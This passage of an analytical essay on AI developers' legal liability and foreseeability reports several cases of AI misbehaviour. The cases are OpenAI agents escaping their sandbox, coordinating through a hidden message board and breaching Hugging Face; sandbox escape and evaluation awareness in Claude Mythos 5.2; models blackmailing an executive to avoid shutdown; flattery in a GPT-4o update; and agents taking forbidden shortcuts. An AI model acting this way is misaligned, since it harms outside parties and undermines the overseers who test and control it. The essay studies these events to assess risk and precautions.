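Nearly all of this record comes from OpenAI, whose conduct is in question. Three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their work can therefore confirm a good deal about how the agents behaved during the breach, but very little about what staff knew in May and June, the months that matter most for foreseeability. The entries that embarrass OpenAI are probably accurate, since it had no reason to invent them. It is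 harder to judge what OpenAI left out, but a court could order it to hand over the messages its staff sent at the time.

### "Entirely foreseeable" or "rare and unexpected"

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and sued it on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, broke its internal policies, and misled the public about how carefully it contained its experiments.

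OpenAI describes the same events as misaligned behaviour in "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists three factors: some of ExploitGym's tasks were impossible, the models persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. It also concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

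The two accounts agree on most of the facts and differ on how surprising the combination was. All three of OpenAI's ingredients were present before July, and OpenAI had partly caused two of them.

- **Impossible tasks.** No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, in OpenAI's internal tests. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI did this analysis after the breach, but the agent with the spreadsheet had already shown in May what an impossible task could lead to.
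- **Persistence.** OpenAI had trained the research model to have it. The longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to join the message board.
- **Messages from other agents.** OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that the habit spread to improvised channels. Its staff had seen the message board twice before the July tests resumed.

The three conditions were uncommon, but they did not occur independently, so their combination was not necessarily very rare. Any agent that was given one of the impossible tasks was persistent by training, had plenty of time and could find the message board through a service it was allowed to use. The combination may well have been rare across everything OpenAI does with its models, but it was close to normal for hard tasks in this evaluation.

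OpenAI has a better argument about the seriousness of the harm. Before July, its staff had seen agents leave notes, reach the internet and take over an internal service. According to OpenAI, they had not seen agents break into another company's live systems. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired every weakness it had identified, and the agents then used different ones. A jury might accept that a reasonable company would have thought the repairs sufficient. But OpenAI had just watched its agents discover an unknown flaw and use it to take administrator control. Repairing that flaw did not reduce their ability to find another, which was the ability ExploitGym was measuring.

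The sandbox is also evidence of what OpenAI anticipated. OpenAI writes that it designed the controls around its test environment against risks that included unauthorised outbound network activity. Like the signs beside the road in Tempe, these controls are hard to explain unless somebody expected what they were meant to prevent. They also show that OpenAI took precautions, so the dispute in a negligence case would be about whether those precautions were still reasonable after 27 June.

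Some of Bonta's allegations are weaker evidence than they first appear. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This would be strong evidence if most of those episodes happened before July and somebody had noticed them. But the complaint's introduction does not date the episodes or define a loss of control, and OpenAI searched its old logs for such behaviour after the breach. Any failures it first found in that search are not evidence of what it knew before the breach. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, his account of the company's state of mind rests largely on OpenAI's own publications, and the internal evidence could strengthen or weaken his case.

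The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out about the breach, though on either account it had been over for days by then. According to Bonta, the company claims that it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's report attributes the discovery to the company's own alert on 19 July, followed by a conversation in which the two companies matched their evidence.

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of the community as a whole, rather than for negligence. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. A victory for the state would therefore not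 establish that OpenAI breached a duty of care to Hugging Face, but it could produce findings about what the company should have expected, which later plaintiffs would want to use. Bonta has kept to this theme since filing, writing in a newsletter on 22 November that the company "disregarded red flags" (quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

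### LASST's suit and the question of knowledge

Seven weeks earlier, on 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had filed a complaint against OpenAI in the same San Francisco court. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. The complaint alleges that about 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 took part in the attack.

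LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, and is suing in civil court under the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the computer crime law, which applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes others to access it. Foreseeability is not enough to meet this standard, because a careless company that should have expected a break-in, but didn't, has not knowingly caused one. LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it must still prove that OpenAI had the necessary knowledge.

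According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the allegation more bluntly, as a claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to restrain them.

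Much depends on what OpenAI must be shown to have known. If it is enough that staff knew agents were getting out of the test environment, the observations of late May and 27 June are strong evidence. If staff had to know that the agents were entering Hugging Face's computers, the record contains no evidence that they did before 20 July. Some agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, around the time the internal team noticed forbidden internet access, but OpenAI does not report that the team saw which sites they visited. Wilful blindness does not fit easily either, because the responders in June investigated the alert and reached a largely correct explanation. Their mistake was to let the run continue, which seems more like poor judgement than a refusal to investigate.

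Citing the METR investigation, LASST also points to reasoning logs in which some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". The logs could help to show that the access was unauthorised. To conclude from them that OpenAI acted knowingly, however, the court would have to treat agent-generated text that no employee had read as the company's own knowledge. A more modest argument is that OpenAI could have found the problem by monitoring the logs, since the agents described it in plain English.

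Before a judge considers any of this, LASST must show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the breach. Hugging Face would be a far more natural plaintiff, but it has not joined the suit, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there are "structural reasons" for its inaction. LASST is asking for an injunction but no damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". As of early December 2026, no ruling on the merits of either lawsuit had been reported.

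### The evaluation OpenAI built afterwards

ExploitGym showed OpenAI how many attacks its models could complete. Nobody had measured how often the models would attack systems outside their assignment until OpenAI built a propensity evaluation after the breach. A court that strictly applied the own-results standard would therefore find no result that predicted the harm, and OpenAI would benefit from not having tested for this behavior earlier.

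Under a broader reading, anything the agents did during an evaluation would be one of its results, even if the scoring missed it. That would include the takeover on 26 June and the alert the next day, which both occurred in ExploitGym runs, but not the incidents in May, which occurred in training. Foreseeability does not justify this distinction, because an engineer who sees an agent get onto the internet without permission learns the same thing from a training run as from a test. The court should count both as actual knowledge.

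Under the reasonable-testing standard, OpenAI is judged by whether a reasonable developer would have measured this propensity before the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI was already running ExploitGym and keeping logs. Someone, or another model, could have made a first estimate by going through those logs and counting the runs in which an agent left its assigned target. OpenAI had a specific reason to do this by 27 June. When it finally reviewed its training records, it found that agents had probed infrastructure they had no legitimate reason to access, and that the rate had risen over one of the runs that produced the research model. In some cases training had rewarded the behaviour.

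The unread logs resemble Uber's unwatched video of its operator, except that nobody could have read all the logs. OpenAI's review covered millions of runs, and the company says hindsight improved its searches. A fair version of the standard would judge OpenAI by what a search designed in June could have found. Such a search would have had a good starting point, since staff already knew about the message board and the forbidden internet access.

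OpenAI makes a stronger claim about monitoring. It says that the system it now uses to watch its models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning of agents that its own staff used for coding but had concentrated less on research runs, which suggests that it could have taken this precaution earlier. But it improved the system after studying this incident, so it would be surprising if the system missed it. An alert also prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it, and the agents carried on for another week after staff received one on 27 June. To prove causation, a plaintiff would have to show that the July alert would have led to a different decision.

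### A result holds only for the settings tested

In the new evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure outside the task could fall more than 100-fold under production settings, with no change to the model. Those settings include a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a harness (the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step).

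OpenAI attributes the 100-fold drop to ChatGPT's settings in one passage and to those of Codex, its coding agent, in another, where it describes the experiments as preliminary. It says the propensity "can" fall by that much, which may describe the best case. It does not give the underlying rates. A 100-fold drop would leave 40 attacks in every 10,000 runs if agents attacked outside systems in 40 per cent of runs under research settings, but only one if they did so in 1 per cent.

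Even a much smaller drop would be a problem for the own-results standard. Suppose OpenAI had built the evaluation in June, run it only under production settings and found almost nothing. It would have had an accurate result to show a court, but the result would have been almost irrelevant, because the agents that breached Hugging Face had no production system prompt, no safety classifiers and no second model reviewing their actions. A result describes a model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and time limit, and changing any of these can make it a poor guide to how the model will behave.

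The same limitation protects OpenAI in other cases. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach, and some of its agents retrieved private data. A customer harmed by the public version could not prove that OpenAI expected the loss just by citing the model's behaviour in ExploitGym. The customer would have to show that the conditions were similar, or that OpenAI knew its production safeguards were unreliable. But OpenAI would know that the tendency existed and that it was relying on those safeguards to suppress it. If it removed one of them to save money, the research result would become very relevant.

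The hundredfold figure is also relevant to the burden of precautions. OpenAI turned off its classifiers because they would have hidden the capability it wanted to measure. That reason does not obviously apply to an instruction to leave other people's systems alone, since ExploitGym was meant to test attacks on an assigned target. Such an instruction would have taken almost no effort to write. But OpenAI has not separated the effect of the instructions from the effect of the rest of the harness, so nobody can tell how much the instruction alone would have achieved.

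### A problem that every laboratory has

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

Much evidence supports the claim that the problem is widespread. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported after the breach that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. On 12 November four nonprofits, whose lawyers include LASST, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in that suit, cites press reports that several of these companies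 were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of incidents in which models acted without human control.

This reply hurts OpenAI more than it helps on foreseeability, because a reasonable developer would anticipate a danger that the whole industry has identified. Timing weakens that argument, since Pusateri was speaking in November and most of the incidents in the nonprofits' complaint came to light after July. Laboratories that learned of the danger from OpenAI's accident cannot have put OpenAI on notice beforehand. The older evidence of foreseeability comes from OpenAI itself, in its decade of work on reward hacking and in the sandbox it built to keep agents off the internet.

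Close observers of the field differed on how surprising the breach was. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called it "exactly what has been predicted", though on more levels at once than even he had considered. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild" and spent part of her account on what had surprised her. These reactions are compatible, because specialists had long expected capable agents to cheat and escape weak containment, but hundreds of agents organising a joint attack through a message board was a much more specific event. The kind-of-harm standard did not require anyone to foresee that event.

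A difficulty shared across the industry matters more when a court decides whether OpenAI breached its duty of care. If no laboratory knew how to contain such agents, a court might hesitate to call OpenAI careless for failing to do so. Common practice in an industry is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Learned Hand, the judge who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* formula, held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

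OpenAI's position is better than the tug owners' in one respect, because nobody sells a sandbox that is certain to hold. But its critics do not need to show that perfect containment was possible, because a developer that cannot guarantee containment has more reason to watch its agents closely and to stop when they do something unexpected. OpenAI showed that it could stop when it took the shared service offline on 5 July and shut down ExploitGym within hours of the alert on 19 July. The difficulty of building a secure sandbox does not explain why its staff let the run continue on 27 June.

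## Two releases with conflicting evidence: GPT-4o and Claude Mythos 5.2

Before the Hugging Face breach, nobody at OpenAI had measured how often its agents would attack outside systems. In two other cases, the developer's pre-release test results looked good, but the developer had a reason to doubt them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers felt something was off. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which had rarely broken the limits of its test environment but had often suspected that it was being tested.

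### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed.

Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, especially those that tested behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. Those users seemed to like the update. OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

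Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.

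The update had scored well, and OpenAI considered whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, feedback had made the problem obvious. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and restored the earlier version over the next two days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many were exposed to the update within a few days.

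### Good scores against a tester's unease

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. But the scores did not contradict the testers' judgment, because neither the evaluations nor the A/B tests measured what had gone wrong.

People often like flattery, so a flattering model should do well in an A/B test. If 90 per cent of sycophantic updates and 70 per cent of sound ones would pass such a test, a pass would be slight evidence that an update is sycophantic. It would multiply the odds of sycophancy by 90/70, or about 1.3.

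OpenAI's training method made the A/B test even less useful. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. If training had taught the model to win approval at the expense of good advice, testers could not have detected the problem by counting approvals.

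The testers' unease was also weak evidence. "Slightly off" could describe almost anything, and it predicts very little if testers say it about most updates. OpenAI does not report how often testers had raised similar concerns about updates that turned out fine. A court should be wary of treating a vague remark as a warning just because it came true.

Still, a vague remark can be a good reason to investigate. OpenAI could have waited a week, asked the testers for examples and written a test for whatever they described, though it presents its choice as one between releasing the update and withholding it. In Hand's terms, that precaution was a small burden for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

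Suppose a user had been harmed after the model praised a dangerous plan. OpenAI would have a good defence under the own-results standard if a court counted only scored evaluations, since informal conversations are hardly structured tests. OpenAI's actual knowledge would include the testers' remarks and the earlier discussions of sycophancy. The reasonable-testing standard would be worse for OpenAI, because its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy and it had not tested whether the update followed them. The user would still have to prove that the earlier version would have answered differently and that the answer caused the harm.

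OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. That promise makes a similar release harder to defend, because a plaintiff could show the jury that OpenAI had recognised the precaution and then skipped it. But a company's own policy doesn't settle what reasonable care requires.

### The weakened sandbox

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that it is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, but with looser restrictions on cybersecurity and biology for approved organisations.

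Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran it in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. It did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The rate was 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. The difference between the two recent models is too small to matter, but the fall from Mythos 5's rate is large.

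*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a test of this type. The researchers give an agent a routine task in a flawed sandbox and place something outside it that would help the agent finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did.

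The rates of 20 to 33 per cent and 3.1 per cent seem to conflict, likely because the higher figures count every agent that reached outside its sandbox, while the lower one counts only those that then used something they weren't allowed to use. A company that deploys the model should care about both, because an agent that only looks around outside its sandbox may still read a client's confidential files, which can itself be harmful.

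Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* he called such ratings "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then makes a judgement.

### A model that suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

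Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a system with this awareness and the ability to deceive could appear harmless in evaluations and act differently once deployed. Test results can also be biased without deception, because a model may be more careful when it thinks someone is checking, as many people are.

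The possible size of the bias follows from some simple algebra. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *r₁* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *r₀* its rate in the others. The measured rate is

*m* = *s* × *r₁* + (1 − *s*) × *r₀*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of Anthropic's sandbox runs, as it did in AISI's evaluation. The measured rate of 3.1 per cent would then be consistent with very different models.

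| Assumption | Rate when it suspects a test | Rate when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It misbehaves only when it suspects nothing | 0% | 77.5% |
| Suspicion makes no difference | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| It misbehaves only when it suspects a test | 3.2% | 0% |

The top row is an extreme case, and nobody has shown that it describes Mythos 5.2. Considering that a situation might be a test is also weaker than believing that it is one. The table shows only that the measured rate does not rule out a much higher one.

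Anthropic could not settle the matter by looking only at the runs in which the model expressed no suspicion of being tested. If suspicion appeared in 96 per cent of 1,000 runs, only 40 would be left, which is too few to estimate a low rate. A model can also suspect a test without writing that down. And the 40 runs might differ from the others in ways that affect behaviour. For example, their tasks might have been easier and given the model less reason to go outside the sandbox.

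Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for signs that it suspected a test. An investigator used interpretability tools to do this, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. The objection is fair, because knowing how often awareness matters is not enough to correct the 3.1 per cent figure without also knowing the direction and size of its effect.

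### What experiments show about the bias

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether models behave better when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated reduced a model's covert actions, which suggests that tests make models look better than they are. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* compares this finding with a 2026 Google DeepMind study of Gemini. Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and it acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking game.

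*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated changed the results little, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed them substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose having opposite effects. OpenAI published the study and benefits from the conclusion that its tests are too pessimistic. The comparison also depends on how well the real situations matched the artificial ones. The experiment on stated purposes does not depend on that match, however, and it fits the Gemini result well.

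The experiment closest to Mythos 5.2 came from a blogger two days after the release. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered a forbidden shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose flaws nobody had planted as a trap.

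Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one line in one environment, but it is more relevant than results from older systems because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model. A model's belief about the purpose of a test seems to matter more than whether it suspects a test at all. AISI's model suspected an alignment evaluation, which is the guess most likely to encourage good behaviour. The 3.1 per cent is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, but nobody knows by how much. There is no good reason to expect the fivefold difference that peralice measured to apply to a different test, but if it did here, the figure would be about 15 per cent.

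Better experiments are possible. Apollo Research notes that testers of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, used white-box steering, a technique that alters a model's internal activity while it runs. If researchers can use steering to reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested, they can repeat the test and compare the rates with and without steering. Steering may also disturb other behaviour, so the result would be an estimate, but it would show the direction and size of test awareness's effect. Under the reasonable-testing standard, a plaintiff could ask why a developer that had the technique did not publish such an estimate for its newest model.

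### A low rate published with a doubt

Anthropic knew before the release that its models could break out of a sandbox. The evidence included real cases as well as the 39 per cent rate for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after such incidents. A favourable score for the next model could be evidence that another escape was less likely, but that kind of failure would still be foreseeable.

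Anthropic was also on notice that its measurements might be wrong. In August, its *Risk Report* (2026) listed as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Acknowledging that possibility is not the same as knowing of any particular higher rate, so a plaintiff could not combine it with the worst row of the table to claim that Anthropic knew its model would escape three times out of four.

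The doubt does affect which precautions are reasonable. Suppose test results put the accounting firm's yearly risk of losing the records at 0.1 per cent, too low to justify the clerk. If the true risk could be five times that, it could reach the 0.5 per cent threshold, and a cautious manager would pay for the clerk. A developer or deployer that knows its estimate is unreliable should choose precautions that make sense across the plausible range of risk.

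Some of those precautions take little effort. O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report flaws, and checking its actions before they run could, alone or combined, reduce how often models reach outside the sandbox. In the best case, the rate fell to one twenty-fifth of the original. A deployer that read this and still gave an agent vague instructions would find it hard to rely on the 3.1 per cent figure.

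Publishing test results also lets users learn about the developer's concerns. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users had no chance to learn that testers were uneasy. Anthropic's customers could read both the rate and the doubt. That helps Anthropic if a customer who ignored the warning complains, but much less if the customer's agent damages a stranger's systems. "Harder to predict" is also not much of a warning by itself, because a customer can't tell from it what to do differently.

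### Blackmail in an invented company

Evaluation awareness may make a dangerous model look safe, but an artificial test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies and gave them harmless business goals. In the main scenario, the model reads in the company's email that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon.

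Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. When the agent faced both replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's plans, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both pressures. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

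Critics called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic conceded much of the point. The researchers had deliberately closed off gentler ways for the agent to protect its goal. They had also placed the affair and the shutdown close together among a few emails, which might lead a model to treat the affair as a clue it was supposed to use. Later, the Gemini study that Gravity7 describes provided good evidence for this objection. In one reasoning trace, Gemini called a similar scenario "a classic puzzle setup" whose solution was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle".

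Anthropic replied that such tests are meant to find failures before they happen to anyone, and that companies are giving agents more access to private information. It also had some evidence that Claude was not just playing along. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This is suggestive, but the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so something else in Claude's reasoning might have led it both to call the situation real and to make the threat. The result also concerns only one model, and Gemini seems to have reacted to artificiality in the opposite way.

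### When an artificial failure is a warning

An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage, and its mistake may explain the failure but does not make it harmless. In a 2026 hacking test, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left its internet access on, as was then its usual practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

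The blackmail rates measure only how often an agent makes a threat once the right conditions have arisen, and only for an agent with few alternatives. The number of attempts in a year also depends on how often those conditions arise, which the study did not measure. Suppose that one office task in ten million combines an imminent shutdown, a damaging secret and no easy way out. A developer whose agents handle 50 million tasks a year should expect five such situations and, at a blackmail rate of 96 per cent, about five attempts. A firm with 10,000 tasks a year has roughly one chance in a thousand of seeing any such situation that year. The study could therefore justify a safeguard at the developer but not at the firm.

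The more closely a test resembles a developer's product, the stronger the case that the developer could have foreseen the harm. A company that sells an agent with unsupervised access to executives' email has already reproduced one condition of the test, and its customers will reproduce another whenever they replace the agent with a newer model. If the blackmail had depended on something no customer would ever do, the study would be a poor warning of real danger. The least realistic part of the scenario is the agent's lack of alternatives, so the developer could rerun it with a human manager the agent can appeal to. The developer could no longer dismiss the threats as a product of the script if they continued, and it would have evidence for an inexpensive safeguard if they stopped.

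## Failures too rare to appear in tests

Anthropic's blackmail study produced failures by staging the conditions for them. Most tests instead sample ordinary work and count the failures, so they can miss failures that are rare. The archive agent completed 500 supervised runs without erasing a protected file. Those runs fall far short of proving that the chance of a loss was negligible, which is what its developer would like a court to conclude.

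### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, and no run affects another. Each run goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a clean record would be very unlikely at some value of *p*, then seeing one is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Statisticians usually set the limit at 5 per cent, so the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open is the solution of

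(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits it to the statistician Hanley, who asked in the title of a 1983 paper whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. A surgeon who has lost none of 30 patients has shown only that the death rate is probably below 10 per cent.

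A developer that runs 10,000 tests without a failure can put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03 per cent. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, because 0.03 per cent is the highest rate that the tests leave open, not the most likely one.

The archive agent's 500 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of 0.6 per cent per job. Under the Hand formula, the accounting firm should pay for a clerk if the chance of losing the records exceeds 0.5 per cent a year. The trials therefore could not show that the clerk was unnecessary, even if the firm used the agent only once a year.

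A plaintiff can misuse the rule too, by treating the upper limit as the actual probability. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using such cautious figures in a decision can backfire. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test results with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand. They also warn that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting decisions. In the clerk example, if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimate after 500 clean runs is 1/502, or 0.2 per cent per job. Another standard neutral choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.5/501, or 0.1 per cent. For a firm with four jobs a year, the yearly risk is 0.8 per cent on the first estimate and 0.4 per cent on the second, and only the first is high enough to justify the clerk.

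Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that uses whatever information is available. For the archive agent, that would include customer complaints and the record of earlier versions. The own-results standard excludes this evidence, which matters most when the tests found nothing.

### 275 million miles without a death

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report that estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

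If the cars killed people, measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. The safer a system is, the longer its developer must test it to prove that it is safe. Even without a death, Uber's roughly 560,000 miles on its Tempe route could have ruled out only death rates above about 490 times the human rate.

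Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has now driven about that far. It reports more than 270 million autonomous miles up to June 2026, with 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about serious injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies in them, and Waymo's comparison counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' caveat that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, while RAND's death rate covers every kind of road. Waymo drove most of these miles after opening its service to the public, so they could help a court decide what the company should foresee now, but not what it could have known when it launched.

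### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. Near misses, where a test run came close to going wrong, also contain information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that their tests had not produced.

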